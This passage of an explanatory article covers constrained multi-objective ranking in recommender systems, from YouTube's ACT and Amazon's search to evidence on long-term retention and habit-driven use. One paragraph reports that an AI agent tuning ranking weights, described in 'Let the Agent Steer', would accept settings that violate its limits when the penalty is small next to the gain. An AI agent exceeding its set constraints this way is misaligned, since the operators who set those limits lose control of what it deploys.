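Changing the threshold shows the trade-off between relevance and safety:

| Risk at which a film counts as unsafe | Reddit's films found in the top ten | Unsafe suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10.75% | 0.50% |
| 0.66 | 11.11% | 0.87% |
| 0.80 | 11.32% | 1.30% |

The last column understates how much riskier the suggestions become, because fewer films count as unsafe when the threshold is higher.

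Although these are limits for individuals, the training doesn't enforce them strictly. Hao and colleagues first removed unsafe films from the training examples, then gave the model a weighted penalty for each unsafe suggestion. Quadrupling the penalty reduced unsafe suggestions from 1.1% to 0.6%. To reach zero by this measure, the chatbot would have to check each film before suggesting it and drop those that fail.

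### Filters, demotion and strict priority

A filter is one such check, which removes items that fail a test and leaves the rest in their original order. In the video example, a filter at 0.45 removes A and leaves B on top. Filters suit rules without exceptions. For instance, *LLMs as Orchestrators* (2026) describes an online shop where every list must satisfy certain business rules, however relevant the products are.

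Demotion, which Facebook used on posts close to breaking its rules, is looser because it makes low-satisfaction videos less common without limiting how many of them people see. If the platform ranks by minutes watched and halves the score of any video with satisfaction below 0.45, A falls below B. But a video with the same satisfaction as A and 13 minutes watched would still score 6.5 and come first.

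Strict priority ranks by one objective and uses the next only to break ties. If satisfaction comes first, C wins, but C would lose to a video with a satisfaction of 0.901 that people watch for only ten seconds. Precise predictions almost never tie, so the second objective rarely affects the ranking. Strict priority makes more sense when the first objective has only a few levels, like the yes, no or indifferent answers in the Twitter audit.

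A filter can also leave a slot empty when nothing passes. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) simulated this in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* with 250 synthetic travellers deciding where to go after work. The benefit of a trip was the traveller's enjoyment minus the time and money it took. One filter allowed a suggestion only if the trip was likely enough to have a benefit of at least zero. Another allowed a suggestion only if the trip was not expected to be much worse than the best alternative. If nothing passed, the travellers chose for themselves.

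| Policy | Average benefit | Suggestions withheld | Worse off than choosing alone | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 33% | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| At least 60% likely to be worth the trip | 0.231 | 62% | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Limited expected regret | 0.242 | 45% | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 41% | 27.8% | 53.4% |

Travellers without a recommender averaged 0.052. The standard recommender improved on that average, but it left almost as many people worse off as better off, which the average does not show. The regret filter closed about half the gap between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge of preferences, and left about a fifth fewer people worse off than the standard recommender did. Even the recommender with perfect knowledge left more than a quarter of people worse off, partly because it did not account for the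 traffic its suggestions caused.

Stricter filters were not always better. The average benefit is

(chance that something passes) × (benefit of what passes) + (chance that nothing passes) × (benefit of choosing alone)

A stricter filter makes the remaining suggestions more beneficial but leaves people to choose on their own more often. When a trip needed at least a 90% estimated probability of being worthwhile, the simulated system made no suggestions. The best regret filter was lenient, with a limit near the top of the range of regret under the standard recommender.

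The percentages come from invented people in a grid city where everyone drives, so they don't carry over to a video feed. A wasted trip across town is also worse than a wasted minute, and a video app that withholds a suggestion has to either show something else or end the session. Few companies that earn money from watch time would want to end it.

### When nothing meets the limits

Some constraints are infeasible, meaning no ranking can satisfy them. With the three videos, no mixture reaches an average satisfaction of 0.95. Two floors can also be feasible separately but not together. The company can reach a satisfaction of 0.8 or an average of 6 minutes, but a mixture that reaches 0.8 gives at most 5 minutes. If a system keeps raising the weight on satisfaction until satisfaction reaches an infeasible floor, the weight grows without limit and minutes eventually have almost no effect on the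 ranking.

De Toni and colleagues show that a filter can sometimes meet a limit on unwanted content only by removing everything. Suppose there are four videos, and the ranker gives the highest score to the only one that the viewer would flag. The filter removes videos with low scores, so it can't remove that one without also removing the other three. If at most 10% of the list may be unwanted, only an empty list qualifies. A separate prediction of what people will flag would help in this case, but similar examples exist for any score.

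The researchers fill the gaps with videos the person has seen before and not flagged, which keeps the list longer but makes it more repetitive. People occasionally flagged a video only on the second viewing, so the guarantee failed until the researchers excluded videos the person had skipped the first time. When they set the limit to zero, the system had to remove or replace everything.

A company therefore has to decide in advance what to do when its limits conflict. It could show a shorter list, use a reserve of approved items, or relax the less important limit first. YouTube's method in *ACT* searches for the smallest weights that meet every floor, but its published algorithm doesn't specify what to do if no weights qualify. Without a rule for this case, the outcome depends on how the software handles an empty set.

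### When the harm classifier is wrong

A constraint limits what the platform measures, which may differ from the actual harm. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 videos are harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of them but also 5% of the harmless ones. Removing every flagged video takes out 900 harmful videos and 4,950 harmless ones, so about 85% of the removed videos are harmless. The platform would then measure zero harmful videos, although 100 remain, because the classifier missed them.

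Ranking can make this worse, because if the 100 missed videos are unusually engaging, the ranker will show them more than their numbers suggest. A floor on predicted satisfaction has the same weakness. A video that should fail will pass if the model overestimates its satisfaction score by enough, and the ranker will then put it near the top if people watch it for a long time. To measure the remaining harm, the platform has to ask reviewers or viewers about a random sample of what people saw.

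It is hard to tell from viewing behaviour which videos people would flag. De Toni and colleagues found that people on Kuaishou watched about the same proportion of the videos they flagged as of other videos. Hao and colleagues had richer data on each film, but annotators still disagreed with some of their labels. In an audit of 50 test cases, annotators judged that the reference films that had passed the safety filter respected the stated sensitivity in only 74%. But in a separate audit of the trained models' suggestions, fewer than 0.5% were judged unsafe.

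Designers must also decide how to treat items with missing data. Hao and colleagues treated films without complete safety information as unsafe, because the model could otherwise have avoided penalties by suggesting obscure films. This is sensible for someone with a severe phobia, but on a video platform the same rule would shut out new creators until someone had reviewed their work.

### Does a threshold hide a value judgement?

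Choosing a satisfaction floor is a value judgement. A company that chooses 0.45 over 0.46 has decided that one more satisfied viewer per 100 showings isn't worth losing ten minutes of watching. A weight of 10 expresses the same judgement more openly, because the exchange rate between satisfaction and watch time appears in the formula.

Thresholds also imply trade-offs that few people would endorse if they were stated explicitly. Under a 1% limit on distressing videos, the system must cut their share from 1.1% to 1% however much that reduces the main objective, but a further cut to 0.9% doesn't count as an improvement. The harm to viewers presumably doesn't change so abruptly at 1%.

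The best defence of thresholds is that no amount of engagement can justify some harms. For example, readers' enjoyment of a false accusation against a teacher doesn't justify spreading it. But this argument supports only limits that apply to each item or person. Under a limit on average harm, the system still shows a harmful post if its engagement outweighs its harm multiplied by the shadow price, just as it would if harm had a fixed weight in the objective.

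Limits are also easier than weights for outsiders to check. Anyone with a random sample of views and a definition of "distressing" can test whether a platform keeps to 1%, but they would need the model's predictions to make much sense of a weight. A company could publish the shadow price next to the limit, so that people could see what it gave up and argue about whether that was enough. It would have to update the figure as conditions changed. If creators began making videos that were both long and satisfying, a satisfaction floor that once reduced watch time by ten minutes per additional satisfied viewer might reduce it by only two, and the company could raise the floor with less loss of watch time.

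## Algorithms that keep constraints satisfied in running systems

The shadow price of a constraint changes whenever the videos, the audience or the prediction model change, so a company can't calculate the right multiplier once and keep it. A running system has to find the multiplier by repeated correction. The basic loop has three steps:

1. Rank items by the primary objective plus each secondary objective times its multiplier.
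2. Measure how each secondary objective turns out.
3. Raise the multiplier of any objective that fell short of its floor, lower the multiplier of any that exceeded it, and rank again.

A common rule for the third step is

new *λ* = max(0, old *λ* + *η* × (floor − measured level))

where the step size *η* determines how strongly the system reacts. The multiplier can't go below zero, because the company has no reason to penalise satisfaction above the floor.

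In the three-video example, A gets 10 minutes and a satisfaction of 0.3, C gets 4 minutes and 0.9, and the two tie when the multiplier is 10. With a floor of 0.45, a step size of 20 and a starting multiplier of zero, the loop runs like this:

| Round | Multiplier | Video shown | Satisfaction | Change to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 0.3 | +3 |
| 2 | 3 | A | 0.3 | +3 |
| 3 | 6 | A | 0.3 | +3 |
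| 4 | 9 | A | 0.3 | +3 |
| 5 | 12 | C | 0.9 | −9 |
| 6 | 3 | A | 0.3 | +3 |

From round 2 onwards, the pattern repeats, with three rounds of A for each round of C. The loop moves back and forth across the tie and so produces the 75/25 mixture that just meets the floor, which no fixed weight could produce.

A smaller step makes the changes smaller but slower. With a step size of 2, the multiplier eventually stays between 9.3 and 10.2, but no one sees C for the first 34 rounds, so a company that updated once a day would miss its floor for more than a month.

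Measurement error and delay also limit how fast the loop can adjust the multiplier. If 1,000 viewers answer a satisfaction survey, the result is uncertain by about three percentage points, so with a step size of 20, chance alone can move the multiplier by 0.6. If the answers take a week to arrive, the system will keep raising the multiplier for days after the feed has improved enough to meet the constraint.

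### Earlier systems at Yahoo, Amazon and Kuaishou

Agarwal and Chen (2016), in *Multiobjective Optimization*, give the example of a web portal where property articles earn more from advertising, but people click more on entertainment articles and spend more time on them. The portal might maximise revenue while keeping at least 95% of the clicks and 90% of the time spent that it would get by ranking for clicks alone.

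Yahoo's researchers called this approach click shaping. *Click shaping to optimize multiple objectives* (2011) divided users into a few segments and calculated how often to show each article to each segment. *Personalized click shaping through lagrangian duality for online recommendation* (2012) extended the method to individuals. The same multipliers apply to every user, so a server that has them can compute each user's plan when that user arrives.

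Ties would still leave some plans undetermined. The researchers dealt with this through strong convexity, giving the objective enough curvature that each set of multipliers leads to exactly one plan. In the three-video example, suppose the company subtracts 0.3*x*² minutes from its objective for showing C in a share *x* of visits. For multipliers between 10 and 11, the best share is then *x* = *λ* − 10, so a multiplier of 10.25 gives C a quarter of the visits. The personal plans did significantly better than the segment plans while balancing the objectives equally well. Both papers report tests on logged data from a real portal, which measured the trade-offs but not how visitors would respond to the new plans over time.

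Amazon built the loop into the training of its product search. The ranking model is a sum of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. Momma, Bagheri Garakani and Sun (2019), in *Multi-objective Relevance Ranking*, updated the multipliers after every tree:

new *α* = max(0, old *α* + *μ* × (error − ceiling))

This is the same update with a ceiling on error instead of a floor. Momma and colleagues set *μ* to 10,000, so an error of 0.0381 against a ceiling of 0.038 would raise the multiplier by 1. They also found that resetting the multiplier to zero as soon as the error fell below the ceiling worked better. In a demonstration with two constraints, the first few trees pushed the errors well below their ceilings. Later trees could then be trained mainly to predict purchases, until an error rose back to its ceiling and its multiplier became positive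 again.

The engineers wanted four kinds of product to appear at least 1% more often near the top of the results, while changing the ranking of purchased products as little as possible. Three of the four kinds carried extra benefits for a group of customers, such as subscribers. Only seven of 144 models with hand-tuned weights met the goals. The constrained method met them with one full-size model after the baseline, and its purchase measure fell by only 0.07%. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the engineers had already used smaller trials to choose the ceilings.

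Momma, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-objective Ranking via Constrained Optimization*, found a similar gap on public web-search data, where only one of more than 200 hand-weighted models met every goal. On Amazon's data, the objectives included reducing search defects, such as showing a cheap zirconium ring to someone searching for a diamond one. Three of the secondary objectives improved by 2% to 4% offline, without a significant effect on purchases. They report that an A/B test confirmed the pattern but give no figures.

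Amazon's multipliers change only during training. If shoppers or products change afterwards, the finished model can exceed its ceilings until somebody trains it again.

Cai, Xue and colleagues at Kuaishou tried to maximise watch time over a whole session while maintaining interactions such as shares and comments (*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, 2023). They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its choices. The standard method, which adds the interactions to watch time with a multiplier, had two problems. Every view produces some watch time, but in a public dataset people liked only 1.6% of videos and commented on 0.24%, so watch time outweighed the rarer signals. Finding good multipliers was also slow, because each combination required a long training run.

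Cai and colleagues instead trained one policy, or rule for choosing videos, to maximise interactions. They then trained a second policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the first. With a single constraint, the ideal second policy satisfies

new chance of a video ∝ (its chance under the interaction policy) × exp(watch-time advantage / *λ*)

Suppose the interaction policy picks video X 80% of the time and Y 20%, and Y has a watch-time advantage of 1 over X. With *λ* = 1, the new policy picks Y 40% of the time. Loosening the constraint to *λ* = 0.5 raises that to 65%, and tightening it to *λ* = 2 lowers it to 29%.

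The live test compared three learned policies with the app's existing ranking model:

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined reward with a multiplier | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two stages | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage policy did better than the combined reward on every measure, and Kuaishou adopted it, but comments still fell. That drop may be noise, since Cai and colleagues treat changes in interactions of about 1% as significant and the comparison covered a single day. The method could also allow a real drop, because it limits how far one policy can move from another and doesn't set a minimum number of comments. Tightening that limit doesn't always help, since interactions in offline tests fell when it was either too tight or too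 loose.

### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

YouTube's engineers change their models constantly and wanted to keep the same balance between objectives when they do. Their Learned Ranking Function, which Wu and colleagues describe, combines a ranking formula with a method for refitting the weights on secondary objectives.

For a viewer reading down the list, the formula ranks videos by P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift, where the lift is what a click adds to future satisfaction. The fraction is the share of viewers who click, out of all those who stop looking at that video. Consider two candidates:

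| | Chance of a click | Chance of leaving | Lift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.2 / 0.25 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 / 0.2 × 4 = 2.0 |

If X comes first, a quarter of viewers click it or leave, and the other 75% go on to Y. The expected gain is

0.2 × 3 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.90

If Y comes first, 80% go on to X:

0.1 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.88

The order with the higher score on top is better, and this holds for any two neighbours. Write *c* for the chance of a click, *a* for the chance of leaving and *r* for the lift. X should come first if

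*c*ₓ*r*ₓ + (1 − *c*ₓ − *a*ₓ)*c*ᵧ*r*ᵧ > *c*ᵧ*r*ᵧ + (1 − *c*ᵧ − *a*ᵧ)*c*ₓ*r*ₓ

Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves (*c*ᵧ + *a*ᵧ)*c*ₓ*r*ₓ > (*c*ₓ + *a*ₓ)*c*ᵧ*r*ᵧ, which means X has the higher score. Swapping two neighbours doesn't change how many viewers get past both of them, so the rest of the list is unaffected. Any list that is out of score order can therefore be improved by swapping neighbours until it is in order.

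The first version YouTube launched ranked by P(click) × lift, with fixed weights on the secondary objectives, and left out the chance of leaving. It raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%) over the previous hand-built formula. Adding the chance of leaving raised the measure by another 0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%).

A third video, Z, shows how the two versions differ. It has a click chance of 0.05, a leaving chance of 0.01 and a lift of 3. Clicks times lift gives Z only 0.15, against 0.6 for X, but the full formula gives it 2.5, just above X. Few people click on Z and hardly anyone leaves because of it, so nearly everyone still sees the next video. Putting Z first gives 0.714 for the pair, compared with 0.7125 for X first.

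Both gains came from the ranking formula. The engineers added constraints in a later launch, after finding that the balance between objectives was unstable under fixed weights.

### Refitting weights to a correlation

To add constraints, the engineers train a separate lift prediction for each objective and rank by a combination:

combined lift = lift₁ + *w*₂ × lift₂ + … + *w*ₙ × lift*ₙ*

The system then updates the weights during continuous training, without waiting for live results. It checks them on exploration data, which YouTube collects by moving a randomly chosen candidate to the top of the list with a small probability and recording how the viewer responds. Ordinary logs would be biased because they mostly contain videos that the current ranking already favours, while a change of weights matters most for other videos.

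On these randomly promoted videos, the system calculates the correlation between the combined lift and each secondary outcome. Each correlation must reach a set minimum. Among the weights that achieve this, the system chooses those that add the least to the original score, measured by the mean squared addition. If the minimum is already met without any addition, the weight is zero.

Suppose there is one secondary objective and its lift prediction has a correlation of 0.2 with the actual outcome. For simplicity, let the primary lift be unrelated to both and vary by the same amount as the secondary lift. The correlation of the combined lift with the outcome is then

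0.2*w* / √(1 + *w*²)

Reaching a minimum of 0.1 requires *w* = 0.58. If a new model raises the secondary prediction's correlation with the outcome to 0.3, a weight of 0.35 is enough. Refitting therefore prevents the drift that a better model can cause under a fixed weight. It also cancels out changes of scale, so if the new model's predictions are all twice as large, the fitted weight halves and the ranking stays the same.

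The engineers can find the weight by solving a quadratic equation when there is one constraint. For several constraints, they found that applying them one after another worked well in practice.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with one change to the model's architecture, which moved a secondary objective by 13.15% before constraint optimisation was launched and by 1.46% afterwards. They consider the second figure small for that metric. The difference is large, but this is a single example, and they don't report how much achieving it reduced the primary objective.

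A minimum correlation sets how strongly the ranking must favour videos that do well on the secondary objective over other candidates, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of the outcome itself. If creators began to upload worse videos across the board, satisfaction would fall, but the correlation could stay the same.

### Automated Constraint Targeting

YouTube's later method, Automated Constraint Targeting (ACT), uses estimated outcome levels. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube picks two random videos from the candidates and shows both in prominent positions, which produces a set of random pairs with known outcomes. To test a set of weights, Chang and colleagues rescore each pair, call the higher-scoring video the winner, and average the outcome over all winners.

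In this invented example, the secondary objective is likes and *w* is the weight on predicted likes:

| Pair | First video's score | Second video's score | Which one got a like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 + 0.1*w* | 0.7 + 0.3*w* | Second |
| 2 | 0.9 + 0.2*w* | 0.4 + 0.1*w* | First |
| 3 | 0.6 + 0.1*w* | 0.3 + 0.2*w* | Second |
| 4 | 0.5 + 0.2*w* | 0.2 + 0.1*w* | Neither |

When *w* is zero, the first video wins every pair, and one of the four winners got a like. When *w* is above 0.5, the second video wins pair 1, and two of the four winners got a like. Above 3, the second video also wins pair 3. If the floor is 50% and the system tries weights in steps of 0.2, it will choose 0.6, the smallest weight that meets the floor. Because the same pairs can test any weights, engineers can compare thousands of settings without trying them on users.

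ACT looks for the weights with the smallest sum of squares that meet every floor, to stay close to the original ranking. For one constraint, this is much the same as finding the multiplier where the basic loop would settle, since any larger weight would sacrifice more of the primary objective than necessary. With several constraints, the smallest weights may not preserve the most of the primary objective, because the sum of squares depends on the units of each prediction. An objective with large predictions needs only a small weight, even if raising that objective greatly reduces satisfaction.

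Testing every combination of weights would quickly become impractical as the number of objectives grows, so the general method searches small groups of related objectives together. YouTube's production version handles each objective separately. Chang and colleagues checked this shortcut by reversing the order of two objectives, and the weight on the first came out the same.

The process repeats at regular intervals, such as once a day. It needs no step size because it starts from zero each time. It also fits separate weights for the production system and for every experimental version, which keeps experiments comparable.

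For the live test, the engineers deliberately built versions of the model that they expected to lower one of two secondary metrics.

| | With a fixed weight | With ACT |
|---|---|---|
| First metric, "a video property" | −13.40% | −2.25% |
| Second metric, concerning video formats | +0.39% | +0.03% |

ACT removed about five sixths of the fall in the first metric. The remaining fall was almost three times the 0.8% change that routine retraining usually causes, so ACT met the floor only approximately.

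The second result is odd because the paper describes the variant as one known to decrease the metric, but the metric rose. A rise would not breach a floor, so ACT had no fall to prevent. The fixed weight may have been larger than necessary, in which case ACT would have chosen a smaller one and let the metric drop back. Chang and colleagues don't explain the rise. The result is some evidence that ACT can hold a metric steady, but only the result for the first metric tests whether it can stop a decline.

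Their check of the offline estimates is more convincing. Across 100 past A/B tests, the estimated changes in the first metric had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual changes, so the estimates accounted for about two thirds of the variation (0.82² = 0.67). They could still be consistently too large or too small, because estimates that were always half the true change would correlate perfectly with it. The paper doesn't report this correlation for the second metric.

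### What the published results leave out

These papers don't make clear what the constraints protect. Wu and colleagues never name the secondary objective whose swings they reduced. In *ACT*, Chang and colleagues mention responsibility as a typical objective of recommender systems, but it is unclear what the two metrics they tested measure. Kuaishou's constraints concerned shares, downloads and comments, which are themselves engagement signals, so a feed could satisfy all of them by spreading posts that provoke furious arguments.

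The papers also take the thresholds largely as given. YouTube's engineers tuned the settings for their correlation constraints in live experiments, but don't say what result they were looking for. Amazon's engineers published a procedure in which they trained a model without constraints, tightened one ceiling at a time to measure the loss in the primary objective, and then applied all the ceilings together. This finds limits that are acceptable to the company, but doesn't show what level of quality shoppers need. *Personalizing Marketplace Policies with Competing Objectives and Constrained Experiments* (2026), which studies a job marketplace, allows for thresholds from different stakeholders, but its method also assumes they have already been chosen.

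None of the papers reports a harm outcome, such as how much material trained reviewers judged harmful before and after. The evidence so far shows how well engineers can stabilise a metric, but it doesn't show that anyone was safer as a result. Companies rarely publish such details, so YouTube may still have constraints on harm.

These methods may also work less well for harm than for likes. Suppose one showing in 10,000 leads to a report. A million random pairs would then produce about 100 reports on the winning videos, so the estimated rate would be uncertain by about 20%. Reducing this to 2% would take 100 million pairs. The company would also have to show users random videos to find out which ones upset them. And because ACT evaluates one video at a time, it can't detect harm that depends on how many similar videos someone has already seen.

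### Deployments and methods from 2026

*Fast and Feasible* (Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-ranking step at Avito, a Russian classified advertising site. The step maximises expected revenue from paid listings under seven constraints, including ones on relevance, fraud and sellers with poor reputations. Every page of search results must satisfy the constraints, which is much stricter than a limit on the average over all searches.

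An exact solver took about 0.6 seconds for a page of 50 listings, and Avito allows 0.05 seconds. The engineers therefore used a simple approximation. It starts from the existing order, which meets every constraint because Avito sets the limits at that order's own level. If the page meets every constraint, the algorithm swaps two neighbouring listings to move the one with higher expected revenue up. Otherwise, it picks a broken constraint and makes a swap that helps repair it. After 750 steps, it keeps the best order it found that meets every constraint. In offline tests, this captured 63% of the exact solver's revenue gain.

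During a 14-day A/B test with about 56 million searches, revenue rose by 2.0% (±0.4 points). Shirokovskikh and colleagues say the method preserved the other metrics, but they publish no fraud figures from the test. The fraud constraint uses a model's predictions and applies to the page as a whole, so a riskier listing can move up if a safer one moves up elsewhere on the page. Meeting the constraint doesn't show whether more buyers lost money, and complaints might take longer than two weeks to arrive.

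*Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a way to run the loop within a single list, for models that generate recommendations one at a time. After each item, the system updates the multiplier according to how far the list still is from its target for the secondary objective. If the first five of ten recommendations contribute too little, the later ones have to contribute more.

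*LLMs as Orchestrators* tested rules that every list must satisfy, which limit how far one category can dominate and set minimums for different sellers and new products. Offline, on a sample of 300 shoppers from Amazon review data, enforcing the rules raised compliance from 72% to 100% but reduced a measure of variety from 0.343 to 0.247.

Google has begun to automate the search for weights in live experiments. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents based on the language model Gemini that tune the ranking of Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos. One agent proposes settings, another rejects weak or unsafe ones, and a third runs A/B tests and collects the results for the next round. The system aims to improve the primary metrics while keeping secondary ones above a baseline, and it has led to several launches. Testing settings on real users avoids errors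 in offline estimates but exposes those users to settings that turn out badly.

Such a search may accept settings that violate a limit. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) describes an agent that tunes ranking weights to maximise a measure of sales influence. The score is ten times the relative gain in that measure, minus a penalty of *λ* × violation² for each limit. If *λ* is 100, a 5% gain adds 0.5 and a violation of 0.05 subtracts only 0.25, so the search would accept the violation. With the same gain, it would reject a violation of 0.1, which subtracts 1.

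Other companies use methods that can improve the balance between objectives but don't guarantee a minimum for any of them. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest model that chooses among 49 combinations of two ranking weights for each request, which raised successful sessions by 0.13%. The model learned from traffic that had received random combinations, and managers can shift the overall balance without retraining it. *GenRec* (2026) describes Netflix's ranker, which gives more weight during training to behaviour that predicts long-term satisfaction.

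When limits are measured against the current system, small losses can add up even if every change stays within them. *AutoLR* (2026) automates changes to a recommender's code and accepts a change only if every protected metric stays within an allowed loss relative to the current version, which includes all earlier accepted changes. If the allowance is 0.1% and fifty accepted changes each use all of it, the metric falls by almost 5%. Avito's limits could loosen in a similar way because they come from the ranking in use at the time. A company can prevent this by also comparing each new version with a fixed reference, such as the metric's level at the start of the year.

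## Whether the conflicts fade over a longer horizon

A platform would need fewer weights and floors if whatever serves its users also served the company in the end. A post by Meta's data scientists, reproduced in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), describes a hunch that "such a trade-off should be avoidable", because more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

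1. People who are dissatisfied with a service eventually use it less or leave.
2. Losing them costs the company more than it gained from whatever put them off.
3. The company can detect the loss in time to act on it.
4. Therefore a company that maximises its long-run profit will serve its users well.

If this is right, watch time and satisfaction conflict mainly because companies stop measuring too soon.

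### Early losses that became gains

Meta sent one group of Facebook users only a few notifications, choosing the most relevant, and at first the time they spent on Facebook fell. Most tests would have ended there, but Meta kept this one running for a year. By then, this group was using Facebook more than the control group.

The conflict between quality and engagement can also fade over time. Quality scores rate an item regardless of who is looking at it, for instance as clickbait or spam. Many participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that higher-quality items tend to have lower predicted engagement, so a platform that promotes quality usually loses some engagement at first. Participants generally believed that many kinds of quality score increase retention in the long run, and two public cases support this belief.

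Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, this group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, mainly because Facebook was no longer demoting clickbait and pages crammed with ads. After two years, the group was less active than other users. YouTube tried the opposite, lowering the scores of "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but exceeded the holdout group's after three months. YouTube's own account of what seems to be the same change mentions only the rise.

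*PinEqualizer* (2026) describes a long-term test at Pinterest of fresh content, which is risky to show because the system can't yet predict who will like it. Pinterest removed fresh content from one group's feeds and the same amount of randomly chosen content from the other group's, so both groups had the same number of items to choose from. The benefit of fresh content for retention eventually outweighed its short-term downside.

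These reversals seem to be exceptions. The experts convened by Sigerson and colleagues largely agreed that a change's long-run effect usually has the same sign as its short-run effect, and that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they are more interesting. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Two months may be too short, since Facebook's notification test took up to a year to turn positive. The experts also named changes to content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more common, and that is where engagement and satisfaction are most likely to conflict.

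If most effects keep their sign, though, most changes that raise engagement at users' expense will keep raising it. Ranking by engagement is one example. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. When researchers gave people such feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The usual rankings also included quality scores and other terms, so engagement predictions may not explain the whole difference. Still, these comparisons and the Twitter audit together suggest that a feed can retain users while showing them political posts they would rather not see.

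The evidence on surveys is thinner. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models that predict survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Other models did not, depending on the survey's wording and how the platform measured retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this correlation. A correlation wouldn't show that ranking by surveys keeps people, because those who already like an app may both rate its videos highly and return more often.

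### Inferring value from return visits

If people come back to what they value, a platform could use return visits to estimate value. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this at Meta. They start from the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, but assume that either self can bring a person back. In their model, the impulsive pull is strong and fades quickly, while the pull of something useful lasts longer.

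In their model, a person's chance of returning at any moment depends on all of their past visits:

return rate = *μ* + sum over past visits of [*α*₁*β*₁ exp(−*β*₁*s*) + *α*₂*β*₂ exp(−*β*₂*s*)]

*μ* is the rate at which the person would visit anyway, and *s* is the time since a given visit. On average, each visit directly leads to *α*₁ further visits through impulse and *α*₂ through value. The impulse effect fades faster, at rate *β*₁, than the value effect, at rate *β*₂.

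Suppose one evening of road-rage clips has *α*₁ = 0.4 and *α*₂ = 0.1, and an evening of repair guides has the reverse. With *β*₁ = 4 and *β*₂ = 1, the values used in most of the paper's simulations, and time measured in days, each evening adds this much to the return rate:

| Time since the visit | Road-rage clips | Repair guides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 a day | 0.80 a day |
| One day | 0.07 a day | 0.15 a day |
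| Two days | 0.01 a day | 0.05 a day |

Both evenings lead to 0.5 further visits in total, so a platform that only counted returns would rate them equally. If it also looked at when people returned, it could see that the clips bring them back within hours and the guides over the following days.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a platform can infer from the timing of visits how much each kind of content appeals to each self. It could then rank by the lasting appeal alone. The proof assumes that the two effects fade at different speeds and that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before. Real feeds don't meet the second condition, because recommenders learn from every visit. The researchers tested the method only on artificial data generated from their own model, so the tests show that the estimation works if people behave as the model assumes.

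The model also leaves out long-term addiction. If a habit kept bringing someone back to an app for weeks after they had stopped getting anything from it, the method would count those visits as lasting value.

### Habit without satisfaction

Habits of this length do seem to exist. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which it counts together as social media.

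For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. About a fifth of the reduction had therefore lasted, which suggests that part of people's normal use comes from habit.

People are glad of some habits, so habit alone isn't a problem. To test whether participants used the apps more than they wanted to, a second treatment let them set daily time limits that they usually couldn't override on the spot. Although nobody paid them to, 89% used the limits, and app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they could stop whenever they wanted.

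Allcott and colleagues combined both results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers from the first year of the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms, and the researchers guided them through setting limits. Reweighting the sample to match American adults increased the estimate.

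These people had not left. Someone who spends two and a half hours a day on social media and wishes it were an hour and three quarters still counts as a retained and especially active daily user. Repeated experience may not correct the mistake either. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) found signs that people paid little attention to how habits form and were partly unaware of their own self-control problems.

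Habit can make optimising over a longer horizon worse for users. If increases in use persist as the reductions did, a feature that adds ten unwanted minutes a day will still be adding about two six weeks after the company removes it. A company that looked only at this week's minutes would ignore those two minutes, but one that maximised use over the year would count them in the feature's favour. The experiment tested only reductions, so applying its result to increases is a guess.

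This evidence doesn't show that people would be better off without the apps. Time limits had no significant effect on overall wellbeing, and paying people to cut down improved it by only 0.09 standard deviations. The estimated loss from overuse, which can't be detected from retention, was $4.62 per person over three weeks. Allcott and colleagues note that people can overuse something and still get a lot from it.

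### Staying because everyone else does

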